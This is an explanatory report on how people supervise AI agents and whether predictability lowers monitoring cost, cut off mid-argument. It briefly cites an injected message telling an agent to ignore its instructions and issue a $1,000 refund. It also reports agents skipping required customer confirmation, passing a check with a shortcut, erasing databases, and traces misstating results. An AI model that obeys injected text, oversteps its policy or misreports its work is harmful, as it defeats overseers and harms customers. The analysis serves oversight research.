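# Does making AI agents more predictable reduce the human attention needed to monitor them?

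## How people supervise AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. Given a goal, it takes an action, reads the result and picks the next action, often with nobody watching, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and analyse data. The person responsible for the outcome, called the supervisor, checks the agent's work and steps in when it goes wrong.

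### An agent that handles refunds

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the parts of an agent as a model, a set of tools and written instructions. For example, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated online shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and a written policy. The agent has fifteen tools, seven of which can change the shop's records, for instance by cancelling an order or starting a return.

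Under the returns policy, the agent must verify the customer's identity, even if the customer supplies an account number, and check that the order has arrived. It must also list the details of the return and get an explicit yes from the customer. The refund may go only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has.

Suppose a customer wants to send back a water bottle that cost $54.04. A run that follows the policy goes like this:

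1. The agent asks for an email address and uses it to look up the customer's account.
2. It fetches the order, which has the status "delivered".
3. It sends the customer the order number, the item and the credit card that will receive the refund, and asks for a yes or no.
4. The customer answers yes.
5. The agent starts the return, filling in the order number, the item number and the card. The order's status changes to "return requested".

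Each lookup, and the return itself, is a tool call, which is a structured message in which the model names a tool and fills in the details the tool needs. Ordinary software then runs the tool and passes back the result. Only the return changes the shop's records, and it leads to a refund.

An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its actions and their results. The trace is the record of that trajectory that a person sees, often with the agent's stated reasoning mixed in. It may include a plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. The trace can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to have a browser agent put a pizza in an online cart. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log showed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart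 held only two.

### What the supervisor looks for

Some failures are plain mistakes. An agent may pick the right tool but enter the wrong item, quote the customer a wrong price, or handle only one of two requests. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed runs by GPT-4o, the best model in their 2024 tests. A wrong detail in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer caused 55% of the failures, and partly handled requests accounted for 19%. Models have improved enormously since then, so those shares are out of date, but a shop manager would still check for the same kinds of failure.

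Violations of instructions are harder to spot, because the result can look fine. If the refund agent starts the return without waiting for the customer to confirm, the shop's database ends up the same as if it had waited. Yao and colleagues concede that their automatic scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, would pass such a run.

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe an agent in a biology laboratory that was asked to compare the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent used a single fly instead of the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. The scientists found the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

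Agents can also cause harmful side effects. The simulated shop allows one return or exchange per order. In one run, a customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but the agent processed the keyboard alone, so the thermostat could no longer be exchanged. Side effects in real systems have been much worse. For example, a coding agent from the software company Replit erased databases. Someone may also try to make an agent cause harm. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender.

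### Approving, watching and reviewing

A supervisor can require an agent to ask for approval before it acts. The agent sends a request, called a permission prompt, and waits for an answer. OpenAI recommends this kind of human oversight for cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments, at least until people have grounds to trust the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks the user to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

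Approval is the only one of these methods that can stop a bad action before it takes effect. It requires the supervisor to be there when the prompt arrives and to know enough to answer it. For the refund, a bare prompt would show the name of the tool, an order number, an item number and a card. To judge it, the supervisor needs to know whether the order has arrived, whether the customer paid with this card, and whether the customer said yes. The tool call contains none of that, so the supervisor either reads back through the conversation or clicks "approve" on trust.

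Anthropic notes that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The software developer Simon Willison says people who must click "OK" every few steps develop "confirmation fatigue", and he does not expect this to lead to safe behaviour.

Watching differs in that the agent keeps going while the supervisor follows the trace as it appears and interrupts if something looks wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced software developers, describes the aim as making sure that the agent stays on track, keeps to the plan and doesn't get stuck in a loop. But the developers mostly didn't watch their agents this way. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning, and only glanced at the log now and then or noticed that a run was taking suspiciously long.

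The interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 people worked at the same company, so they may not represent developers in general. The interviewers also suspect that the developers could skip watching because they had cut the work into small, quick tasks. Even on small tasks, though, a single agent writes faster than people can read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second. An average adult reads about five.

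After noticing an error, the supervisor still has to interrupt in time. If the refund agent skips the question to the customer, there may be only a moment before the return goes through. An interrupted agent may also be hard to correct. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent mid-run didn't get it back on track, and that the only option was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

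Reviewing happens after the agent has finished. The 17 developers talked about this form of supervision the most. It is convenient because the supervisor chooses when to do it, but by then any damage has already happened. For example, a shop manager who discovers in the morning that a refund went to the wrong card has to get the money back.

Reviewers also have to understand work they didn't do. The developers found agent-written code slower to understand than their own. One who wanted to change a font size spent quite a while working out how the code fitted together. When an agent fixes an error that a reviewer found, it may also change other parts of the work, so the developers felt they had to review all of it again.

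How long a review takes depends heavily on whether the supervisor checks the result or the steps that led to it. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that was asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The answer is two place names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages to reach it, totaling 7,230 words, or about half an hour's reading. The gap is smaller for the refund agent. A supervisor can see where the money went with one look at the database, but has to read the conversation to find out whether the customer agreed.

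Researchers don't all divide supervision this way. Passi and Singh treat approvals as part of watching. Both they and Dhanorkar and colleagues (Passi worked on both studies) also count preparation as oversight: writing the agent's instructions, listing actions it may never take, and agreeing on a plan before it starts. Good preparation probably leaves fewer errors, but somebody still has to find those that remain. In practice, people combine methods. A shop might hold large refunds for approval, let small ones through, and review a sample of the small ones at the end of the day.

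### Why attention is the scarce resource

Supervision was manageable when an agent worked for a minute and then handed back the result. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a team at OpenAI that began with three engineers and built a software product of about a million lines without writing any of the code by hand. Single runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept. As the agents produced more, people's capacity to check the work became the bottleneck, and Lopopolo calls human time and attention "our one truly scarce resource". The team responded by handing nearly all of the review to other agents.

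Anthropic has run into the same limit. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises a study that the company published in October 2026 about its own workforce. By August, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In sessions where a person and an agent take turns, the agent spent about 80% of the time waiting for the person. Yet reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even the non-technical staff more than half of their working week. These employees work at an AI company, so they are not typical users.

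Even an ordinary user's agent produces a lot to monitor. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each instruction from the user set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. It also produced an average of 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at a normal speed.

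A person who runs several agents at once has more to read and also has to keep track of what each agent is doing. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly work this way, most commonly with three sessions at a time. The developers lost track of which session was doing what. They returned to sessions to find that the agent had been stuck, or had been waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen. One couldn't remember what instructions they had given. Each time developers switch between agents, they have to remind themselves where the work stands, which takes attention away from checking it.

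It's also hard to tell which agent needs help without checking on it. According to Fortin, one Anthropic engineer likened the job to looking after small children, who can sound equally upset about a cut finger and a drink they can't open. The supervisor has to check both.

If a shop's refund agent handles a thousand conversations a day and each takes two minutes to read, reading them all takes about 33 hours, more than four people could do in a working day. The manager will therefore read only some of them, and has to decide which ones and how many are enough.

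One proposed way to reduce the attention that monitoring takes is to make the agent more predictable. This could mean that the agent treats the same request the same way every time, that its trace is easy to follow, or that it makes mistakes only in places the manager has learned to check. Predictability would help if it let the manager read fewer conversations, or read them faster, and still catch as many bad refunds.

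A drop in the hours people spend monitoring an agent doesn't by itself show that the agent needs less attention. After a month of correct refunds, a manager may stop opening the conversations, and the time spent checking falls to almost nothing regardless of what the agent is doing. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people relax and miss the rare failure. The need for attention has fallen only if the manager who reads less still finds the refund that went to the wrong card and the one the customer never agreed to.

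## What it means for an agent to be predictable

A shop manager who calls the refund agent predictable could mean any of five things:

1. The agent gets the same result whenever it repeats the same task.
2. It takes the same steps each time.
3. It fails on particular kinds of task or step, so a person can learn where to expect errors.
4. Its own estimate of whether it has succeeded is accurate.
5. Its conduct is legible, meaning that someone watching can quickly tell what it is doing and why.

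An agent can have some of these properties and lack others. Researchers can measure whether an agent repeats its results and steps, and how well it assesses itself, without anyone supervising it. Whether its errors form a learnable pattern and whether its conduct is legible depend partly on the person supervising it. An experienced manager may notice that the agent struggles with gift cards, while a new manager sees only scattered mistakes.

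Much of the evidence comes from a group at Princeton. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to define twelve measures of agent reliability. Its term "predictability" can mislead, because it covers only how accurately an agent assesses itself. The paper classifies repeated results and repeated steps as "consistency", and it doesn't measure legibility or how easily a person could learn an agent's error pattern.

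### The same result

Agents vary from run to run because language models pick their words partly at random. A setting called temperature can turn that randomness off, but small differences remain. For instance, a busy server processes requests in different batches, which changes how numbers are rounded.

Rabanser and colleagues imagine a customer asking an airline's agent about a refund for the same order five times, under identical conditions. The agent approves the refund three times and refuses it twice. Their measure of this, outcome consistency, starts from *p*, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task. The score for the task is

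(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's overall score is the average across tasks. A task on which the agent always succeeds scores 1, and so does a task on which it always fails. A task on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the answer from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². The airline agent scores 0.04, regardless of whether approving or refusing was correct.

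In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues used another measure, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* runs of the same task. Pass@k, by contrast, is the chance of at least one success in *k* runs. Increasing *k* can lower pass^k but never raise it, and the reverse is true of pass@k.

Suppose two agents that handle refunds are each right 90% of the time. The erratic agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at every task. The steady agent succeeds every time on 90% of tasks and fails every time on the rest.

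| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| Chance of eight successes in eight runs (pass^8) | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Chance of at least one success in eight runs (pass@8) | over 0.99 | 0.90 |

### Errors a person can learn to expect

The erratic agent could get any refund wrong, so the manager has no reason to check one conversation rather than another. The steady agent fails on the same tasks every time. If those tasks are refunds for orders paid for with gift cards, the manager can learn to check those and skip most of the rest. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that when an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, its developers can fix those failures or put safeguards around the tasks.

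A shop rarely gets exactly the same request twice, so knowing that the agent failed on one order helps only if the manager can identify the next order like it. If the failing tenth of tasks have nothing visible in common, the steady agent's errors will look random to the manager, even though its outcome consistency is a perfect 1.0. Only the steady agent makes errors that a person could learn to expect, but its consistency score doesn't measure whether anyone would.

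### The same steps

Two runs can reach the same result through different actions, so researchers measure steps separately from results. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two. Rabanser and colleagues use two measures that both compare every pair of runs on the same task.

One measure of consistency compares runs by the shares of their actions that were lookups, messages, returns and so on. The difference between two runs is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the runs have no type of action in common. The consistency score is 1 minus the average divergence.

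The other measure compares the order of actions. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence into the other's (the Levenshtein distance), and divides by the length of the longer sequence. The score is 1 minus the average of these fractions.

Suppose the refund agent looks up the customer, fetches the order, asks for confirmation and starts the return. On a second run, it starts the return before asking for confirmation. If a message to the customer counts as an action, both runs have the same mix of actions, so the action-mix score is 1.0. Turning one sequence into the other requires substituting two of the four actions, so the order score is 0.5. The new order also breaks the shop's policy, but only the order score reflects the change.

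Rabanser and colleagues add a measure of how much an agent's use of time and money varies from run to run. An analysis agent that makes 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on an identical request is hard to budget for. It is also hard to supervise, because a long run could be normal or a sign that the agent is stuck.

### Accurate self-assessment

If an agent could tell when it had failed, a manager could check only the work the agent was unsure about. Rabanser and colleagues test whether agents can do this by asking the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. They then check the ratings in two ways.

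Calibration is whether the stated confidence matches the success rate. Of the tasks an agent rates at 80%, about 80% should be successes. To calculate it, the researchers sort the tasks into groups by confidence. If a group holds *n* of the *N* tasks, with average confidence *c* and actual success rate *a*, then

calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*/*N*) × |*a* − *c*|

where the sum runs over the groups.

Discrimination is whether the agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. If every success is paired with every failure, the score is the share of pairs in which the agent gave the success higher confidence. An agent that assigned confidence at random would score about 0.5.

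Suppose the steady refund agent reports 90% confidence on every refund and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration is a perfect 1.0, but its confidence scores don't help the manager decide which refunds to check. To set a threshold for checking, the manager needs an agent with good discrimination. Such an agent can be useful even if its percentages are all too high, because the manager can still start with the refunds it rated lowest.

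Rabanser and colleagues base their overall predictability score on a third measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). They subtract it from 1. The agent that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.91. An agent that always reports 50% and is right half the time scores only 0.75, although it is just as well calibrated and its confidence is no worse at showing which tasks it will get right. A higher "predictability" score can therefore mean only that the agent makes fewer mistakes.

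### Legible and predictable motion

Research on robots distinguishes predictable behaviour from legible behaviour. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines predictable motion as what an observer would expect given the robot's goal, and legible motion as motion that lets an observer work out the goal quickly and confidently. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that the two can conflict.

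The observer reasons from goal to action in one case and from action to goal in the other. If you know someone wants coffee, you expect them to put beans in the grinder, and if you see them doing that, you infer that they want coffee.

When a robot reaches for a green object next to a red one, the predictable motion is to go straight to the green object. But the start of that path would look much the same if the robot were reaching for the red object, so an observer who didn't know the goal would have to wait to find out. A more legible path bends away from the red object early on. This lets the observer identify the goal sooner, but someone who already knew the goal wouldn't expect the detour.

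Dragan and Srinivasa put this into mathematics by giving each path a cost, such as its length. They assume that people expect robots to be efficient, so the most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost. For legibility, they model the observer as using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

The path so far is more probable under a given goal if it is an efficient start towards that goal. A motion is legible if the true goal gets a high probability early in the motion. With only one object on the table, the straight reach is both predictable and legible, which is probably why people tend to treat the two as the same.

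*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that a moderate detour made a robot's goal clearer to novice observers, but that exaggerating the motion beyond a certain point confused them and made them less confident about the goal.

The refund agent has a similar choice. Returns, exchanges and cancellations can all begin with the same two lookups. An agent that goes straight through them is doing what a manager would expect, but a manager who joins halfway can't tell which of the three tasks is coming. If the agent first opened the returns policy, the step would be unnecessary, because the policy is already in its instructions, but it would show the manager that a return was coming. Unlike the robot, the agent can also write "I'm going to process a return", although that helps only if it then processes one.

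It's less clear how much legibility improves supervision. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites several experiments in which legible motion conveyed a robot's intent better, but describes the effects of legibility on the quality of people's feedback as largely unexplored.

### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. In the airline version of τ-bench, agents change bookings and issue refunds. The group used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. In GAIA, agents answer 165 questions by browsing the web, running code and reading files.

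Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Real deployments often use a higher temperature, so the researchers warn that agents may be less reliable in practice than in these tests.

The group publishes its scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Outcome consistency, averaged over the two benchmarks, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, with a median of 0.70. With five runs, a task scores 0.36 if one result differs from the other four and 0.04 if the results split three to two. An agent that scores 0.70 therefore had mixed results on between 31% and 47% of tasks. Even an agent with the top score of 0.87 had mixed results on between 14% and 20%.

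Five runs also make an agent look steadier than it is, because an erratic agent will sometimes get the same result five times by luck. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 in this test rather than 0. The erratic refund agent would average 0.71 rather than 0.64, and would succeed on all five runs for 59% of its tasks.

Older figures from the same project are too low because the preprint's formula gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, even when nearly all the results were the same. The group later corrected the formula.

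Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. All 15 agents scored higher for their mix of actions (0.77 to 0.90) than for the order (0.58 to 0.78). Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern, and suggest that agents need more stable planning as well as better choices of action.

They also report that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, and so varying more between runs. The tracker's scores support this better for steps than for results. One agent with 44% accuracy scored 0.76 for consistency in the order of its actions, while the most accurate agent, at 80%, scored 0.63. But the four most accurate agents had the four highest scores for outcome consistency. Accuracy isn't the same as size, so this doesn't refute the finding,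 but it would be wrong to conclude that weaker agents generally give steadier results.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with some progress on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA. This may be because the airline agent has a limited set of tools and rules, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways. Stronger models have come out since May 2026, so the exact scores are dated.

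Self-assessment improved unevenly. Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were much better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures by confidence, was weaker, at 0.54 to 0.75 across the 15 agents. On the airline tasks, most agents' confidence gave almost no information about which tasks they had got right, so setting aside the least confident answers would have left the rest about as accurate as before. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most agents had some ability to pick out their failures, but newer models were generally no better at it than older ones.

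The repeated runs used identical wording, but customers word the same request differently. The researchers therefore had another model rewrite each task with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, without changing its meaning. Some agents' accuracy hardly changed, while others became clearly less accurate, mostly on GAIA. Consistency on exact repeats may therefore overstate how similarly an agent will treat two customers with the same problem.

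### An agent that is always wrong

An agent can be predictable and still be useless. One that fails every task has an outcome consistency of 1.0, and if it also reports zero confidence each time, its calibration is perfect too. Its errors are easy to learn, and it may be perfectly legible.

An agent can be consistent without being accurate. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that model, one of the oldest tested, an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page gives the newer model a much higher accuracy, 60.3%, but an outcome consistency only slightly higher, at 0.80. Haiku was consistent largely because it kept failing the same tasks. Some agents were also more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, and Rabanser and colleagues think this was probably for the same reason.

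Outcome consistency is therefore informative only alongside the success rate. It also doesn't measure *how* an agent fails. If the refund agent sends the money to the wrong card on one run, refunds the wrong item on the next and does nothing on the third, it scores 1.0 because all three runs failed. The manager can expect the next run to fail too, but doesn't know which error to look for.

### An agent that takes different routes

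The opposite case is an agent that always reaches the right result but takes different steps each time. Its outcome consistency is 1.0, but its step scores are low. Rabanser and colleagues don't regard this as a fault in itself. An agent that knows several methods may cope better when one is unavailable, and they suggest leaving the step scores out of the total where flexibility is valuable. But varying the steps makes an agent's work harder to audit and undo.

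The variation matters to a supervisor mainly when how the agent reaches its answer is part of the task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. By that standard, the laboratory agent that used a single fruit fly failed, even though its answer passed.

The step scores don't distinguish harmless variation from harmful variation. In the four-step example, the order score falls to 0.5 if the refund agent harmlessly swaps its two lookups, fetching the order before the customer's account, and it falls just as far if the agent starts the return before the customer has agreed to it.

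## Monitoring cost and the argument that predictability lowers it

Monitoring cost is the human attention needed per task to catch a given share of an agent's errors. That share is the catch rate. If a refund agent makes ten errors and the manager notices nine, the catch rate is 90%.

Monitoring time alone is a misleading measure because a manager can always cut it by checking less. A fair comparison of two agents measures how much attention a manager needs to catch the same share of each agent's mistakes.

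The comparison should also hold false alarms constant, because a manager who cancelled every refund would stop all the bad ones without reviewing any. Counting errors treats a $5 mistake the same as a $1,000 one, so a shop might prefer to measure the share of lost money that its manager catches.

### Measuring attention

The simplest measure is review time, from when a supervisor opens a piece of work to when they accept or reject it. But a short review is hard to interpret, because the trace may have been clear or the supervisor may not have read it properly.

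Researchers can also count how often a supervisor stops or corrects the agent. Eye tracking records how often and for how long a person looks at each part of the screen, including quick glances at a log that a review timer would miss.

All of these are also measures of trust. In their review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) list quick decisions, few interventions and few glances as signs that a person trusts a machine. They also warn that busy people may leave a machine alone because they have no attention to spare. If people look at an agent less after a change, the agent may have become easier to monitor, or they may trust it more.

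The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire that people usually fill in after a task. They rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own effort, frustration and performance. The ratings can show that one six-minute review was much more tiring than another. But they rely on people's own impressions, so a supervisor who missed half the errors may believe the review went well.

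Another method is to give people a second task and see how much of it they get done. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagine someone guiding a robot through a wood while counting finches. If a new interface lets the person find more finches without slowing the robot, the robot is taking less of their attention. They cite an experiment in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot. People got much more arithmetic done when the robot handled more of the driving, and their performance was marginally better too, although very few people took part.

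None of these methods measures the catch rate. Experimenters can calculate it because they know where the errors are, often having planted them. A shop manager doesn't know which errors went undetected, so to estimate the rate, someone would have to recheck a random sample of refunds, including ones nobody reviewed the first time.

### How often to look

Long before AI agents, researchers studied how pilots and plant operators divide their attention among instruments. In 1964 the psychologist John Senders proposed that the faster an instrument changes, the more often a person has to look at it. He based this on a theorem from signal processing, which states that a signal whose highest frequency, or bandwidth, is *W* can be reconstructed from 2*W* evenly spaced samples per second. By this rule, a person has to look at a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.08 cycles per second about every six seconds,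 and at one with a bandwidth of 0.64 about every 0.8 seconds.

Multiplying by the length of a look gives the share of a person's time that the instrument takes up:

share of time = 2*W* × length of each look

Each look takes longer when the person has to read the instrument more precisely. Adding up the share of time each instrument takes shows whether one person can monitor a whole panel. For example, if each look lasted 0.4 seconds, four dials with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 would take up 96% of a person's time, leaving no room for a fifth.

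*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested the rule on five students. The students watched four dials with those bandwidths for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Looks per second rose almost linearly with bandwidth, with a slope of 2.44, compared with the theorem's 2. In later experiments with six dials, the slope was 0.61. People looked at the slow dials more often than the rule required and at the fast ones less often, perhaps because they forgot where the slow pointers had been. Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 people and got similar results. The rule therefore predicts which dials get the most attention better than it predicts how much attention each gets.

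In this model, predictability depends on bandwidth, since a reading from an instrument that changes slowly stays accurate for longer. But an instrument can change quickly and still be predictable. For example, anyone who has watched a pendulum swing for a minute can predict where it will be next.

In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (1966), Senders, Elkind and colleagues suspected that their pointers swung too much like pendulums because they had built the signals by adding sine waves together. In a follow-up experiment, they replaced these signals with filtered random noise of almost the same total bandwidth. The four people who watched the new dials called them "much harder" to monitor and felt more tired after an hour. People had looked away from the dials about 5% of the time in the other experiments, but only about 0.5% of the time with the random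 signals, though the second figure comes from only two of the four people.

The same team also worked out a model in which the next look depends on what the last one showed. The observer accepts a small risk of missing a crossing, and waits until the risk has grown to that level. Suppose a pointer varies around zero with standard deviation *σ*, and the last reading was *Y*. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the pointer's position now and its position some time later, which starts at 1 and falls as time passes. The best guess of the later position is *ρY*, with a standard deviation of *σ*√(1 − *ρ*²). The observer should look again when

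*ρY* + *nσ*√(1 − *ρ*²) = *L*

where *L* is the limit and *n* sets the accepted risk (about 2.33 for a 1% risk).

Suppose the limit is two standard deviations from the average, and the correlation decays exponentially with a time constant of ten seconds. If the last reading was at the average, the observer can wait 6.7 seconds. If it was halfway to the limit, the observer can wait 1.3 seconds. Doubling the time constant makes each reading a better predictor of later ones and doubles both waits. The observer can therefore check a more predictable pointer less often at the same risk of a miss, which is the same kind of saving as less monitoring effort at a fixed catch rate.

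A pointer moves continuously, so after a safe reading it will probably stay safe for the next few seconds. A refund agent, however, can get ten refunds right and the eleventh wrong because that customer paid with a gift card. The kind of refund may therefore help the manager predict errors better than the time since the last check.

### The value of looking

Carbonell's later model, which Eisma and colleagues summarise, accounts for the harm a missed event would do, which Senders's rule leaves out. Looking at one instrument means putting off looking at the others. The risk of leaving an instrument unwatched is the harm done if its reading crosses the limit, multiplied by the chance that it will, and that chance grows with the time since the last look. The best strategy is always to look at the instrument with the highest risk.

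For the shop manager, a 2% chance of error on a $1,000 refund is an expected loss of $20, while a 10% chance of error on a $54 refund is an expected loss of $5.40. The manager should read the conversation about the large refund first, even though the agent is five times as likely to get the small one wrong. A predictable agent helps because the manager can estimate those chances.

People don't always look where they should. The SEEV model, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value, predicts where they actually look. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give it as

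P(looking at an area) = *s*S − *ef*EF + *ex*EX + *v*V

S is how much the area stands out, EF is the effort of looking there, EX is how often the person expects something to change, and V is how much it matters. The lower-case letters are weights. Wickens and Sebok studied pilots in a realistic Boeing 747 cockpit and found a correlation of 0.85 between the model's predictions of how the pilots would divide their attention and how they did divide it.

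SEEV accounts for predictability through its expectancy term. Gore and colleagues give the example of an altimeter during a controlled descent. The reading keeps changing, but at a constant rate, so the pilot expects no surprises and the model sets expectancy to zero. The pilot then looks less often, which saves attention while the descent stays steady but may delay noticing a problem. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested an extended version of SEEV against data on pilots who failed to notice unexpected events.

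People rely on salience even when monitoring simple dials. In *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023), 33 people watched six dials, and in half the trials they could see only the area around where they were looking. Without peripheral vision, they no longer divided their attention effectively, because they had been relying partly on glimpses of fast-moving pointers as well as on what they had learned about each dial. A shop manager gets no such cue from a conversation they haven't opened, unless the software flags it, so they depend much more on knowing in advance where the agent tends to fail.

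### How many agents one person can run

Olsen and Goodrich looked at a related problem, which is how many robots one person can operate at once. They define neglect time as how long a robot keeps working acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", since most of the work is thinking and is hard to time.) The share of a person's time that one robot takes up is

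interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

and the number of robots that one person can run, called the fan-out, is the inverse:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of help. It takes up a fifth of the supervisor's time, so the supervisor can run five agents. While the supervisor helps one, the other four keep working.

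A legible agent can raise the fan-out by shortening the interaction. Before giving an instruction, the supervisor has to work out what the agent has been doing, and Olsen and Goodrich think this is probably the biggest limit on how many robots a person can run. If a clearer trace cut the interaction from five minutes to four, the supervisor could run six agents.

Predictability can also affect how long a supervisor is willing to leave an agent alone. Olsen and Goodrich report that people step in sooner when they don't trust a robot, and set it more cautious goals when they don't understand what it can do. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore splits neglect time into how long a robot can run by itself and how long the person thinks it can. The study found that older models overestimated fan-out, the number of robots one person can run. In its model, fan-out falls further below what the robot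 would allow as the gap between the robot's ability and the person's estimate widens.

If the coding supervisor checks after 10 minutes instead of 20, they can run only three agents. If they wait 40 minutes, each agent may spend half that time stuck or doing the wrong thing. A supervisor who knew how the agents usually behave could avoid checking too early or too late.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean less monitoring for the same amount of work. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. A coding agent running at half speed would work for 40 minutes before it needed help, so the supervisor could run nine agents instead of five, but would still spend five minutes of attention on the same amount of work.

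Fan-out also excludes errors that nobody notices. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that is quickly approaching its target but heading into a dead end. Similarly, a refund agent that pays the wrong card doesn't slow down or stop. A supervisor could keep five such agents busy all day and miss most of their mistakes.

### An example with 100 refunds

Suppose an agent handles 100 refunds and gets ten wrong. Each review takes six minutes and never misses an error, and the manager wants to catch nine of the ten.

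If the errors are spread evenly and nothing marks them out, the manager has to read about 90 conversations to catch nine of the ten errors, which takes 540 minutes. If nine of the errors are instead in a fifth of the refunds, which the manager can recognise because, for example, the orders were paid for with gift cards, reading those 20 conversations takes 120 minutes. This is less than a quarter of the time, although the agent is no more accurate.

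The saving depends heavily on how concentrated the errors are:

| Errors in the recognisable fifth | Reviews needed to catch nine | Total time | Monitoring cost per refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (spread evenly) | 90 | 540 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| 5 | 84 | 504 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
| 8 | 60 | 360 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 9 | 20 | 120 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

With five errors in the recognisable fifth, the gift-card refunds go wrong four times as often as the others, and most managers would notice. But knowing the pattern saves only six reviews. After reading all 20 gift-card conversations, the manager still has to find four of the five errors among the other 80, which takes about 64 more reviews. A weak pattern helps more when the target is lower. To catch only five errors, the manager could read the 20 gift-card conversations instead of 50.

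Making the agent more accurate doesn't have the same effect. If it made five evenly spread errors instead of ten, catching 90% of them would still take about 90 reviews. Accuracy does save attention if the manager wants to limit the number of missed errors rather than the share. A manager willing to miss one error would need 90 reviews when there are ten errors, but only 50 when there are two.

Reviewers miss some errors. If they caught only 80% of the errors in the conversations they read, a manager reading the 20 gift-card conversations would find about seven errors, and finding seven without a pattern would still take about 90 reviews. The pattern would save just as many reviews, but neither manager could expect to catch nine errors, since even reading all 100 conversations once would reveal only eight.

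A learnable error pattern or accurate self-assessment reduces the number of reviews, while legibility shortens each review. If a clearer trace halved the review time without hiding errors, the manager with no error pattern to rely on would need 270 minutes, and the manager with one would need 60.

### The argument in five premises

The case for making agents predictable in order to save attention rests on five premises:

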